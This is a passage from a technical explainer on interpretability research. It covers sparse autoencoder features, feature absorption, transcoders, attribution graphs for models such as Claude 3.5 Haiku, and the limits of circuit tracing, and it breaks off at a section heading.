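One reader of the Apollo Research post by Bushnaq and colleagues argued that an SAE may find the right concepts even if it divides them up differently from the network, and that researchers can work out the difference from later layers. One of the writers replied that this defence works equally well for neurons, which describe the activations without error. Anyone who has to use later layers to work out how to combine the SAE's features is still doing the job that the SAE was supposed to do.

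The reader agreed that this was a fair point, but answered that concepts are much harder to recognize in neurons, and that just knowing which ones a network represents would be a great achievement. The reader also thought it moot whether researchers describe the network with "red square" or with "red" and "square", because the network doesn't use these concepts anyway and researchers are only translating. They can recover the effect of "red" by adding up the effects of "red square" and "red circle". The reader is right that "red square" doesn't misrepresent the outputs, but the extra edges matter for a circuit, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of colours and shapes.

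Another suggested test is to change a feature and watch the output, which researchers have done successfully. In 2024, Anthropic strongly activated an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in its Claude model, and the model kept bringing up the bridge. The feature wouldn't have had this effect if no later part of the model used it.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2024) showed that an intervention can also mislead when it replaces part of an activation vector with its value from another input. Suppose neuron P is 1 for red pictures and 0 for blue ones, but P doesn't affect any later neuron. Neuron Q is 0 for every picture, but a later neuron would react strongly if Q became active. A researcher tests the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) by copying the value along it from a red picture into a blue one. The blue picture's activations change from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). This activates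 Q, which changes the output, so the diagonal looks like the network's colour feature even though the network never used Q to represent colour.

Even an intervention without this flaw can't distinguish a "red square" feature from separate "red" and "square" features. Removing "red square" turns off R and S, and so does removing both "red" and "square".

### Circles and other shapes

In *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Mendel questions whether a list of separate directions can describe a layer at all. He points to language models in which the days of the week lie in order on a circle, an order that a list of seven weekday features leaves out. If superposition fully explained the geometry, features would get whatever directions kept interference low, and their exact positions wouldn't matter much.

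The order of the weekdays around the circle matters if the network computes with it. Suppose one layer rotates the circle by a seventh of a turn, so that Monday moves to Tuesday and Sunday to Monday. One angle describes the whole operation. If the circuit instead has a node for each weekday in each layer, Monday's edge to Tuesday has a weight of 1, but Monday also has edges of 0.62 to Monday and Wednesday, −0.22 to Sunday and Thursday, and −0.90 to Friday and Saturday. All 49 edges are nonzero, and anyone reading the circuit would have to notice that they all follow from one rotation.

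Mendel also offered a reason why SAEs might work well even if their features aren't what the network computes with. In a space where sentences with similar meanings lie close together, a sentence about blue boats would be near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about boats. An SAE could find "blue" and "boat" there because people write a lot about both, regardless of how the network used the space. Mendel thought it quite likely that a better theory would replace superposition, and expected that theory to explain the success of SAEs as a side effect.

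The two circles found for weekdays and months don't show that such shapes are common. Mendel argues that researchers found them first because two-dimensional circles are easy to see. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes curved structure as abundant, and compares SAE features to the blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. One response is to let a feature have several dimensions, as Fel and colleagues did with the loop of curve orientations. SAEs can help find such features, because clustering the dictionary's directions can reveal which ones belong to the same shape.

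### When the strength of a feature changes its meaning

Strengthening an activation without changing its direction doesn't always produce more of the same feature, although it should if features are directions. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) scaled up InceptionV1's activations for a photo of a cougar, and the model eventually classified the photo as a cheetah.

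Because of ReLUs in later layers, changing a feature's strength can change the direction of the later activations, even when the feature's direction in the earlier layer stays the same. Suppose a feature of strength s feeds two later neurons, ReLU(s) and ReLU(2s − 3). At s = 1 their activations are (1, 0), and at s = 3 they are (3, 3), which is a different direction.

Each on/off pattern of the later ReLUs corresponds to a region of the earlier layer's activation space, called a polytope. Within a polytope, the rest of the network is linear apart from a constant, so a step in a given direction has the same effect from any starting point. Black and colleagues suggest that a feature is a group of neighbouring polytopes with similar effects. A circuit diagram with fixed edge weights would then be valid only within one such group.

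"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" tested this view on InceptionV1 and GPT-2. It predicted more polytope boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class, and found a small but statistically clear difference that grew towards the output. It also predicted that scaling activations would change the predicted class where boundaries are dense, but many changes happened far from the origin, where boundaries are sparse. Some directions in GPT-2 kept the same meaning across many polytopes.

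Directions therefore seem to be a decent approximation within the usual range of activations. The number of polytopes grows exponentially with the number of neurons, and Black and colleagues were unsure whether the extra accuracy was worth it.

### Feature splitting and absorption

If SAEs recovered the network's own units, their features shouldn't depend much on the SAE's settings. But larger dictionaries often split a feature into narrower ones. This is called feature splitting, and it may turn a "math" feature into "algebra" and "geometry". In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE with one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with an uppercase "L". They consider this fairly harmless because both features are easy to find and recombine.

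"A is for Absorption" describes a worse problem, called absorption, in Gemma 2, an open language model from Google. One sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature fires on nearly every word that starts with S, but not on "short", where a separate feature for that word fires instead. The "short" feature's direction is only slightly similar to the "starts with S" direction. But the feature fires about five times as strongly as the main one does on other words, so it contributes about as much first-letter information.

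To check this, Chanin and colleagues removed the "short" feature and found that this affected spelling the first letter far more than removing any other feature did. When they took the "starts with S" component out of the feature's direction beforehand, removing the rest had no significant effect. So the network does use the first letter of "short", but the SAE has moved that information into a feature that seems to be about something else.

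The sparsity penalty causes an SAE to merge features when one always accompanies another. For example, "starts with S" is present whenever "short" is. If the two have perpendicular directions of length 1, the penalty for representing both is 2 with separate features and 1.41 with a merged one. In a toy experiment, an SAE recovered four independent features perfectly. When the researchers changed the data so that one feature appeared only with another, the SAE merged the two directions and stopped firing the general feature whenever the specific one was active.

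Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the several hundred language model SAEs they tested, and wider and sparser SAEs had more of it. This is a problem for circuits because a diagram with an edge from "starts with S" to the letter S would look complete and work for most words, but it wouldn't show that "short" is an exception. A full account might need an extra edge for each word that has absorbed the feature.

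### Is there one true dictionary?

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features, such as one for the phrase "make sure", improved the reconstruction because the smaller SAE had nothing like them, which shows that the smaller SAEs were incomplete.

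One study trained a second SAE on the directions in a large SAE's dictionary to test whether the large SAE's features are atomic. The second SAE split the "Einstein" feature into features for scientists, famous people, Germany and words that start with E, among others. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73% of the time, against 20% by chance.

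This is good evidence that large dictionaries contain combinations. It doesn't show that the parts of these combinations are the network's units, because the parts come from another sparse dictionary and account for only 55% of the variation in the original directions. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size to suit the task and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

Even SAEs of the same size can learn different features. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, with different random starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing if another SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.7. About half of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction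 and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

As a group, the unstable features covered similar subspaces in every run, as if each SAE had used different axes for the same region. In an artificial dataset, Gerasimov and colleagues put 20 features in a single plane and spread 80 others more widely. The 80 reappeared almost every time, but the 20 only about a quarter of the time. This suggests that some of the disagreement comes from structure with several dimensions, which different SAEs split into features in different ways.

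The features an SAE learns also depend on the amount of training data. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on up to 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. In one setup on Gemma 2, the share of features that closely matched one in the reference rose from 2% after 5 million tokens to 29% after 50 million. The reconstructions were already close to the reference's, so a good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE's features have stabilized.

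Reproducibility is still a useful check. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the features often got plausible automatic explanations, but few reappeared in other runs. Even a reproducible feature may not be one the network uses, because every run trains on the same activations. In the example with R and S, "red square" would probably appear every time.

### Does removing a feature matter?

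Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, tested features that respond to a single word or its close variants, because it's unusually clear what such features should do. They removed each feature and measured the model's score for its word. In 178 of 208 layer tests across several models, the score fell significantly more than when they removed comparable features. Removing features in early layers mostly affected the output through later layers, while removing them in late layers affected it directly.

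The results also depended on who had trained the SAE. On the small model Gemma 3 1B, removing features from one collection of SAEs had a significant effect in 9 of 26 layers, while removing features from another had a significant effect in 18 of 25. Removing features from a third collection, trained on Llama models, hardly changed the word's rank, but the language model was also different in that case. Cho and colleagues recommend repeating causal tests whenever researchers switch to another family of SAEs.

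These tests are good evidence that many SAE features contain information the model uses. They don't show that each feature is a separate unit, because what an experimenter removes depends on how the SAE divided the activations.

### Four definitions of a feature

Researchers disagree partly because they mean different things by "feature". Leask and colleagues mean a property of the input that the model computes. This definition ties features to meaning, which the weights alone can't supply. As a reader of the Apollo Research post pointed out, someone who knew every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still couldn't tell whether it was safe without knowing what A and B were. But a property of the input doesn't specify any connections within the network, so an account of a circuit must also explain where the network represents the property and how later layers read it.

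If a feature is a direction, edge weights are easy to calculate, as in the table for R and S. But every direction then counts as a feature, including the diagonal.

A stricter definition requires a feature to have both a characteristic trigger and a characteristic effect. By this definition, "red square" is not a feature in the network with R and S, because its effect is just the effect of "red" plus the effect of "square". It is a feature in the network with the single neuron that fires only for red squares. Both results are correct, but the definition means that researchers can't choose the nodes first and look for the edges later.

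A feature might also be a by-product of a mechanism. Parameter decomposition takes this approach, treating a piece of the weights as the basic unit and a feature as whatever that piece reads or writes. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features …?* similarly calls for features that are a property of the weights and that researchers can recognize without the full dataset. In the network with R and S, the weights into R pick out "red" and the weights into S pick out "square", regardless of how common red squares are.

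### Exact descriptions and simple ones

Accuracy alone can't choose between these units. Let h be a layer's activations, D a matrix whose columns are any dictionary of directions, f the strengths of those directions on some input, and e whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Then h = Df + e by definition. If W is now the matrix that multiplies h in the next layer,

Wh = WDf + We

The rewritten network has the same outputs as the original on every input for any dictionary, even one with random directions, as long as the rewrite keeps the error term. A bad dictionary only makes f, WD or e harder to understand.

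We therefore need another criterion, and the obvious ones can conflict. With R and S in the next layer, sparsity favours "red square" because it lowers the average penalty from 1.4 to 1.05. Counting edges favours "red" and "square", which need two edges instead of four. If the next layer has only the neuron that detects red squares, a single edge from "red square" is enough, because red circles and blue squares leave that neuron at zero. Counting edges therefore gives different answers for the two networks, as it should. An SAE trained on the earlier layer can't distinguish between them.

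Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition that makes the graph of the whole model as simple as possible. They suggest using activations or gradients from several layers, penalizing connections between features, or splitting up the weights directly. At the time, they doubted that any public method could handle all their examples. A transcoder, a sparse network trained to reproduce a layer's output from its input, can still learn a single feature for "red square" if that combination is common enough.

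## How are learned features joined into circuits?

A dictionary of features provides the nodes of a circuit, but researchers must still find the edges between them. In InceptionV1, they could read the edge between two neurons from the weights. In a language model, each feature is a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, and two features usually have an MLP layer between them, so no single weight connects them. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) leave the network unchanged and estimate how much each SAE feature affects the output. Other researchers replace the MLP layers with transcoders, which are simpler, so that they can calculate the effect of one feature on another directly.

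### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues write each activation vector as its SAE reconstruction plus whatever the SAE missed:

x = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + ε

This is the usual SAE formula with the error ε included. Keeping the error leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but an experimenter can change any single feature, or the error, and observe the effect.

The next step is to choose a behaviour and a number m that measures it. For subject-verb agreement, the inputs come in pairs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and m is the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". The indirect effect of a feature is the change in m when the network runs on the first input with that feature set to its value on the second.

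Measuring this directly takes a separate run for every feature, which is far too slow for a large dictionary. A gradient gives a quick estimate:

indirect effect ≈ (∂m/∂a) × (a₂ − a₁)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the feature's activations on the two inputs, and ∂m/∂a is the slope of m at a₁. One backward pass gives the slopes for all the features.

The estimate can be badly wrong if the effect passes through a ReLU. Suppose m = ReLU(a − 1), with a₁ = 0 and a₂ = 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0. A better method averages the slope over ten evenly spaced points between the two values. Here the points run from 3 down to 0.3 in steps of 0.3, and the slope is 1 at seven of them, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Marks and colleagues found that the quick estimate was accurate for most features but too low in the earliest layers, so they used the average.

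Researchers average each node's effect over many inputs and keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold. They score the edges in a similar way. When an input has no natural counterpart for comparison, they measure the effect of setting the feature to zero instead.

### How small can the circuit be?

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues hold every node outside it at its average value and calculate

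faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where M is the full network and ∅ is the network with every node held at its average. If the full network scores 4, the averaged network scores 1 and the circuit scores 3, the faithfulness is 2/3.

In the small language model Pythia-70M, a circuit of about 100 learned features was enough to explain most of the model's performance on subject-verb agreement. The larger Gemma 2 2B needed about 500. Circuits made of neurons needed around 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of the performance.

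Part of this advantage comes from the error terms. An error node is a whole vector and can carry much more information than one neuron, so comparing node counts isn't quite fair. Removing the attention and MLP error nodes did limited damage, but removing the residual stream error nodes severely disrupted the model. The test also skips the first third of the circuit, where features tend to respond to specific words that differ between the examples used to find the circuit and those used to test it.

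The team chose a high threshold to keep the circuits readable. The circuit for sentences like "The girls that the teacher sees have" has 86 nodes in Pythia. Some of its features detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the relative clause, and information about the subject moves to that position so that the singular "teacher" doesn't determine the verb. This is a sensible algorithm, but the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21, which means it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

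### Removing gender from a classifier

In the most practical test, Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to guess a person's profession from a short biography. The training data included only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They then found the classifier's circuit, examined its features, and removed those that seemed irrelevant to profession, such as ones that promote language associated with women. In Pythia, they removed 55 of the circuit's 67 features.

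They tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

| Pythia classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Features removed | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| Features removed, then retrained on the original data | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the accuracy on professions for the worst-performing of the four groups.

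Removing random features had almost no effect, so the choice of features mattered. The researchers couldn't repeat the procedure with neurons because they couldn't tell what most of the neurons meant. Even when they used the balanced data to choose which neurons to remove, accuracy on professions reached only 75.5%.

This is good evidence that the labels were accurate enough to be useful, but it isn't evidence about the edges, because the procedure only needs a list of features that affect the output.

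### Why transcoders make the edges simple

In a sparse feature circuit, the effect of one feature on another depends on which neurons between them happen to be active. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoid this by replacing the MLP layer with a transcoder:

MLP(x) ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

This looks like the formula for an SAE, but x is now the input to the MLP layer, and the sum approximates the layer's output. Each feature reads from the residual stream along its encoder direction e and writes back along its decoder direction d.

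The direct effect of a feature s on a later feature t is then

aₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

where aₛ is the activation of s. Suppose s writes along (0.6, 0.8) and t reads along (1, 0.5). The product of the directions is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so s adds 3 to the input of t when its activation is 3, and 6 when its activation is 6. With ordinary neurons in between, doubling s could turn some of them on or off and change the effect by some other factor. As *Circuit Insights* (2025) explains, the formula separates the activation, which depends on the input, from the connection, which doesn't.

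Attention complicates this because features on different tokens can only affect each other through attention heads. A head calculates an attention pattern, a set of weights for how much each token takes from each earlier one, and multiplies the vectors it moves by a fixed matrix. The pattern depends on the input in a complicated way, but researchers can record it on one prompt and treat it as a constant. If a head gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.5, every feature on "Dallas" passes through that head at half strength. Researchers also hold constant the amount by which each normalization step rescales the residual stream. The only nonlinear step left is then each feature's own activation function.

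*DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs in an image generator, using the same architecture and training for both. In all six comparisons, the transcoders were as accurate as the SAEs or slightly more accurate at the same sparsity, even though a transcoder has to imitate a computation and an SAE only has to copy a vector.

### Replacing every MLP layer

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, uses a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later layers. For example, the approximate output of the MLP in layer 3 is the sum of contributions from features in layers 1, 2 and 3.

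Cross-layer transcoders can shorten the path through a circuit because language models often seem to repeat a step across layers. On a prompt that asks what is to Copenhagen as Croatia is to Zagreb, separate transcoders for each layer gave a path through seven features that all meant "Copenhagen". The cross-layer transcoder needed only features in the first layer. On one analogy prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for separate transcoders.

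Ameisen and colleagues build what they call a replacement model by substituting a transcoder for every MLP layer and keeping the original attention layers. The largest one for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts the original got wrong and easy ones where it was more than 80% confident. Errors accumulate in the replacement model because each layer works on the approximate results of the layers before it.

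A replacement model that agrees with the original only half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer. So for each prompt the researchers build a local replacement model, which adds the transcoder's error back in at every layer and token and keeps the attention patterns and normalization fixed at their values in the original model. Its outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because adding a dictionary's errors back guarantees a match whatever its features are.

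### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of the local replacement model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible next tokens. An edge's weight is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the later one, summed over all direct routes between them. The weights of the edges into a feature therefore add up to its total input. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that these direct effects are exact but leave out any effect a feature has on the attention patterns.

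The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They take the absolute value of each edge, rescale the edges into each node so they add up to 1, and follow every path back from the output to measure each node's influence on it. Suppose the output gets 75% of its input from feature X and 25% from an error node, while X gets 60% from feature Y and 40% from another error node. Y's influence on the output is 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. The two error nodes together have an influence of 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55, so more than half of the output would come from nodes that nobody can interpret.

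Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence. This typically leaves one node in ten and about one edge in 500. The same calculation gives a score for the whole graph: the share of the influence that comes from the words of the prompt without passing through an error node. On one prompt, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders.

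A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group features with similar roles by hand. For example, three features for the word "digital" in different contexts can form one group if all that matters for the prompt is that the word starts with D.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) starts the graph from the score of a probe, a simple classifier that detects a concept in the residual stream, rather than from an output word. The graph then shows which features made the concept detectable.

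### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then find the capital of Texas, or it might have memorized that Dallas goes with Austin.

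In the graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and features for "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals in general. Both groups then activate features that promote "Austin". The graph also has a shortcut around this two-step route, so the model seems to use both routes at once.

The researchers tested this in the original model by pushing groups of features below zero. Suppressing "Texas" was not the first test; suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on the features for capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals. When the researchers suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

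The swap is the most convincing of these tests. Suppressing a group of features could damage the answer for many reasons, but it is hard to see why inserting "California" would produce "Sacramento" unless later parts of the model look up the capital of whichever state is represented. However, the swap doesn't test each edge separately, and some swaps with places that aren't US states required a stronger intervention.

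Lindsey and colleagues hold the features fixed up to a chosen layer, so any effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. Effects on other features are therefore less reliable evidence than effects on the model's output, and the researchers give the output the most weight. They also chose their labels and groups before running the tests.

### Adding 36 and 59

Arithmetic is a useful case because researchers can test a feature on every problem of a given kind. Ameisen and colleagues tested features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path through the graph computes the last digit, 5, from 6 and 9, while others estimate the size of the answer, and combining these results gives 95.

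The ones digit needs an intermediate step, for a reason that follows from the form of the features. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers. Write g for the contribution of the first and h for that of the second. For any such feature,

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

If a feature adds a separate contribution from each number and fires when their total is above zero, it can't fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 without also firing for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. Both pairs of sums use the same four contributions, so if the totals for the first pair are both positive, at least one total in the second pair must be positive too. No single feature can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The graph instead has features for particular combinations, such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9", which feed later features for the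 sum.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the paths are separate, and the 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. The 8 may be a coincidence, because by the same reasoning suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

Even for addition, the researchers mislabelled many features when they had only examples of text to go on. For instance, they labelled a feature for "6 plus 9" as a feature for sums that end in 5. Features for something like refusal are probably harder to label, and there is no complete list of problems to check them against.

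### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even those examples capture only a small part of what the model does.

Error nodes are one reason for the failures. They have no incoming edges, so a path traced back to one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling, which it refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the researchers couldn't find out where the refusal came from. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the graphs for safety, because a transcoder is likely to do badly on unusual prompts.

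The graphs also show only active features, although a feature may matter because something has turned it off. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that promote "can't answer", and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, one has to explain why the "can't answer" features are inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, but this method works only if someone already suspects what might be missing.

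Feature splitting is another problem. The team wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" but found no feature that was active on all of them, and the features became narrower as the transcoder grew. Grouping features by hand avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of work and makes graphs for different prompts harder to compare.

### Why did the head look there?

Frozen attention patterns can hide the most important part of a computation. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The original kind of attribution graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, which shows only that the model copied the name. Researchers had already explained how induction circuits do this copying in simple transformers, so the newer method explained less here than the older one.

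Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extend the graphs to cover this. A head decides how much one token attends to another by comparing a query from the first with a key from the second. Leaving out normalization and position, the score is

score = qᵀ W k

where q and k are the residual streams at the two tokens and W is a fixed matrix. If q and k are each a sum of features, multiplying out the formula gives one term for each pair of features, plus terms for the constants and errors. Two features on one side and three on the other give six pairs, and a hundred on each side give 10,000. The researchers list the pairs by size and look at the largest.

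Researchers tracing a circuit also need to know which attention heads carried each edge between features. Transcoders make this difficult because features many layers apart can interact through long chains of heads. If each layer has ten heads and a chain can also skip any layer, five layers allow 11⁵ chains, or about 161,000. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by using SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, which makes each edge span only one layer. But the edges then pass through the original MLP layers, so this method loses the simple connections that transcoders were meant to provide.

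In the "Aunt Sally" example, some heads first copy information from "Aunt" to "Sally". Other heads, at the second "Aunt", then attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of these heads, the model stopped copying and suggested generic names for aunts. This result agrees with the induction circuit and also identifies which features the heads match on.

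Kamath and colleagues got a less expected result when they applied the method to questions like "The color of a banana is yellow?" Some heads attend strongly when the colour and the fruit match, and others when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to change the model's answer from "yes" to "no". They found no clear evidence that the model works out the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question.

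Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) applied the method to 129 multiple-choice questions. The model's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 48.1% after a statement of harmful intent. One feature related to refusal interfered with attention to the correct answer, and weakening it raised accuracy to 93%.

A list of feature pairs still doesn't fully explain an attention pattern. The head turns its scores into weights with a function called softmax, which makes each weight depend on all the scores, so one token's weight can rise because another token's score fell. Error nodes are a problem here too. In a question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found that the model attends to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but they couldn't trace how that feature arose because of the errors.

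Differences between very low attention scores hardly matter, because softmax turns them all into weights close to zero. One recent proposal for improving dictionaries is therefore to train separate ones for queries and keys, and to have them reconstruct only the dimensions that most affect the attention pattern.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares queries and keys with and without a chosen feature to find the directions on which they match. This method needs no dictionary, but somebody has to choose the feature first. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model to attend to fewer tokens. The resulting model needed about one-sixteenth as many token pairs as ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. The research group OpenMOSS replaces the attention layers with sparse units as well,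 and Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, can now produce such graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B.

### Right outputs, wrong mechanism

Even a graph without errors could misrepresent how the original network works. Unlike an SAE, which only describes a vector, a transcoder stands in for a computation, and two different computations can give the same results. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) demonstrates this with a network that takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values.

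On ordinary data, a transcoder learned the network's real method, with one feature for when each number is positive and one for when it is negative. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated point, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed a new feature that fires on p and outputs p:

p × ReLU(λ(p · x) − b)

The original network has no counterpart to the new feature. The feature helps only because it lowers the sparsity penalty, by letting the transcoder handle p with one active feature instead of three. The features for the first three numbers shifted so that they stay off at p.

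Here is a simplified version with three numbers. Let λ be 1 and b be 2, and suppose the feature for the first number has become ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), with similar changes to the other two:

| Input | Original network | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.1, 1, 1) | (1.2, 1.1, 1.1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

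If the last two inputs are rare, the transcoder will do well on its training data. But at (1, 1, 1), changing the first number affects all three outputs, even though the original network treats the numbers separately. A circuit diagram based on the transcoder would therefore contain connections that don't exist in the original network.

A possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the network's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. In the toy model, this removed the memorized feature but left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, because some of the small responses may be interference from superposition. He describes the work as very preliminary.

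The toy model has only one layer, but cross-layer transcoders can also misrepresent computation that spans several layers, according to *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*. Suppose layer 1 detects that a city is in Texas, and layer 2 uses this to activate "southern state". A faithful account has two features with an edge between them. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single feature in layer 1 that writes "Texas" to the first layer's output and "southern state" to the second's. Both outputs are correct, and the sparsity penalty favours this version because only one feature is active, but the resulting diagram merges the network's two steps into one.

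The paper demonstrates this kind of rewriting in a toy model that computes logical functions, and gives early evidence of similar discrepancies in real language models. This makes the short paths from cross-layer transcoders harder to interpret. The single "Copenhagen" feature may usefully summarize seven repetitive steps, or it may hide an interaction. Ameisen and colleagues noticed that in the separate transcoders, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthened each other from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph did not show.

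When the same change was made to the local replacement model and the original model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. The mismatch grew considerably over later layers. Influence in the graph was still a fairly good guide to which features matter to each other, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and measured effects. The graphs therefore seem more trustworthy for short steps and broad groups of features than for long chains of exact edges.

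### Cheaper edges, and more than one prompt

Building these graphs takes a lot of computation, mostly to train the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder takes about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for Gemma 2 2B and about 3,800 hours for the 9-billion-parameter version. Each graph then covers only one prompt, so the Dallas graph doesn't show whether the model finds the capital of France in the same way.

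In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) use existing SAEs to look for one circuit per task. They run the model on many inputs and record its feature activations. For each later feature, they then fit a linear formula that predicts its activation from those of earlier features, with an L1 penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. Each nonzero coefficient becomes an edge between two features. The method needs no gradients through the model and no interventions. On a benchmark made mostly of small networks with known circuits, it found the right structure about as well as leading intervention-based methods, in a fraction of the time.

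The method's drawback is that it measures only which features tend to occur together. In the network where neuron R reads only "red", the regression would find the right edge as long as the data contain some red things that aren't square. If every red thing were square and every square thing red, the regression could not distinguish dependence on colour from dependence on shape, but changing one of them in the network would show which one R depends on. Yin and colleagues therefore aim to find which features depend on which, not the exact causal effect of each edge.

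Transcoders also make it possible to study circuits beyond single prompts, because the connection dₛ · eₜ between two features is the same for every input. But Ameisen and colleagues found these fixed connections hard to understand for most features, because many of the largest ones link features that are never active together.

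## Can circuits be read from the weights between features?

Researchers call the fixed connections between features "virtual weights." A readable map of them would apply to every prompt, just as the weights between InceptionV1's curve detectors apply to every photograph.

The virtual weight from an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

v = eₜ W dₛ

Here dₛ is the writing direction of s, eₜ is the reading direction of t, and W is the product of any matrices on the route between them. The direct route through the residual stream has no matrices, so the virtual weight is eₜ · dₛ. On a route through an attention head, W is the head's fixed matrix, and the attention pattern scales the result.

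### Why reading and writing directions differ

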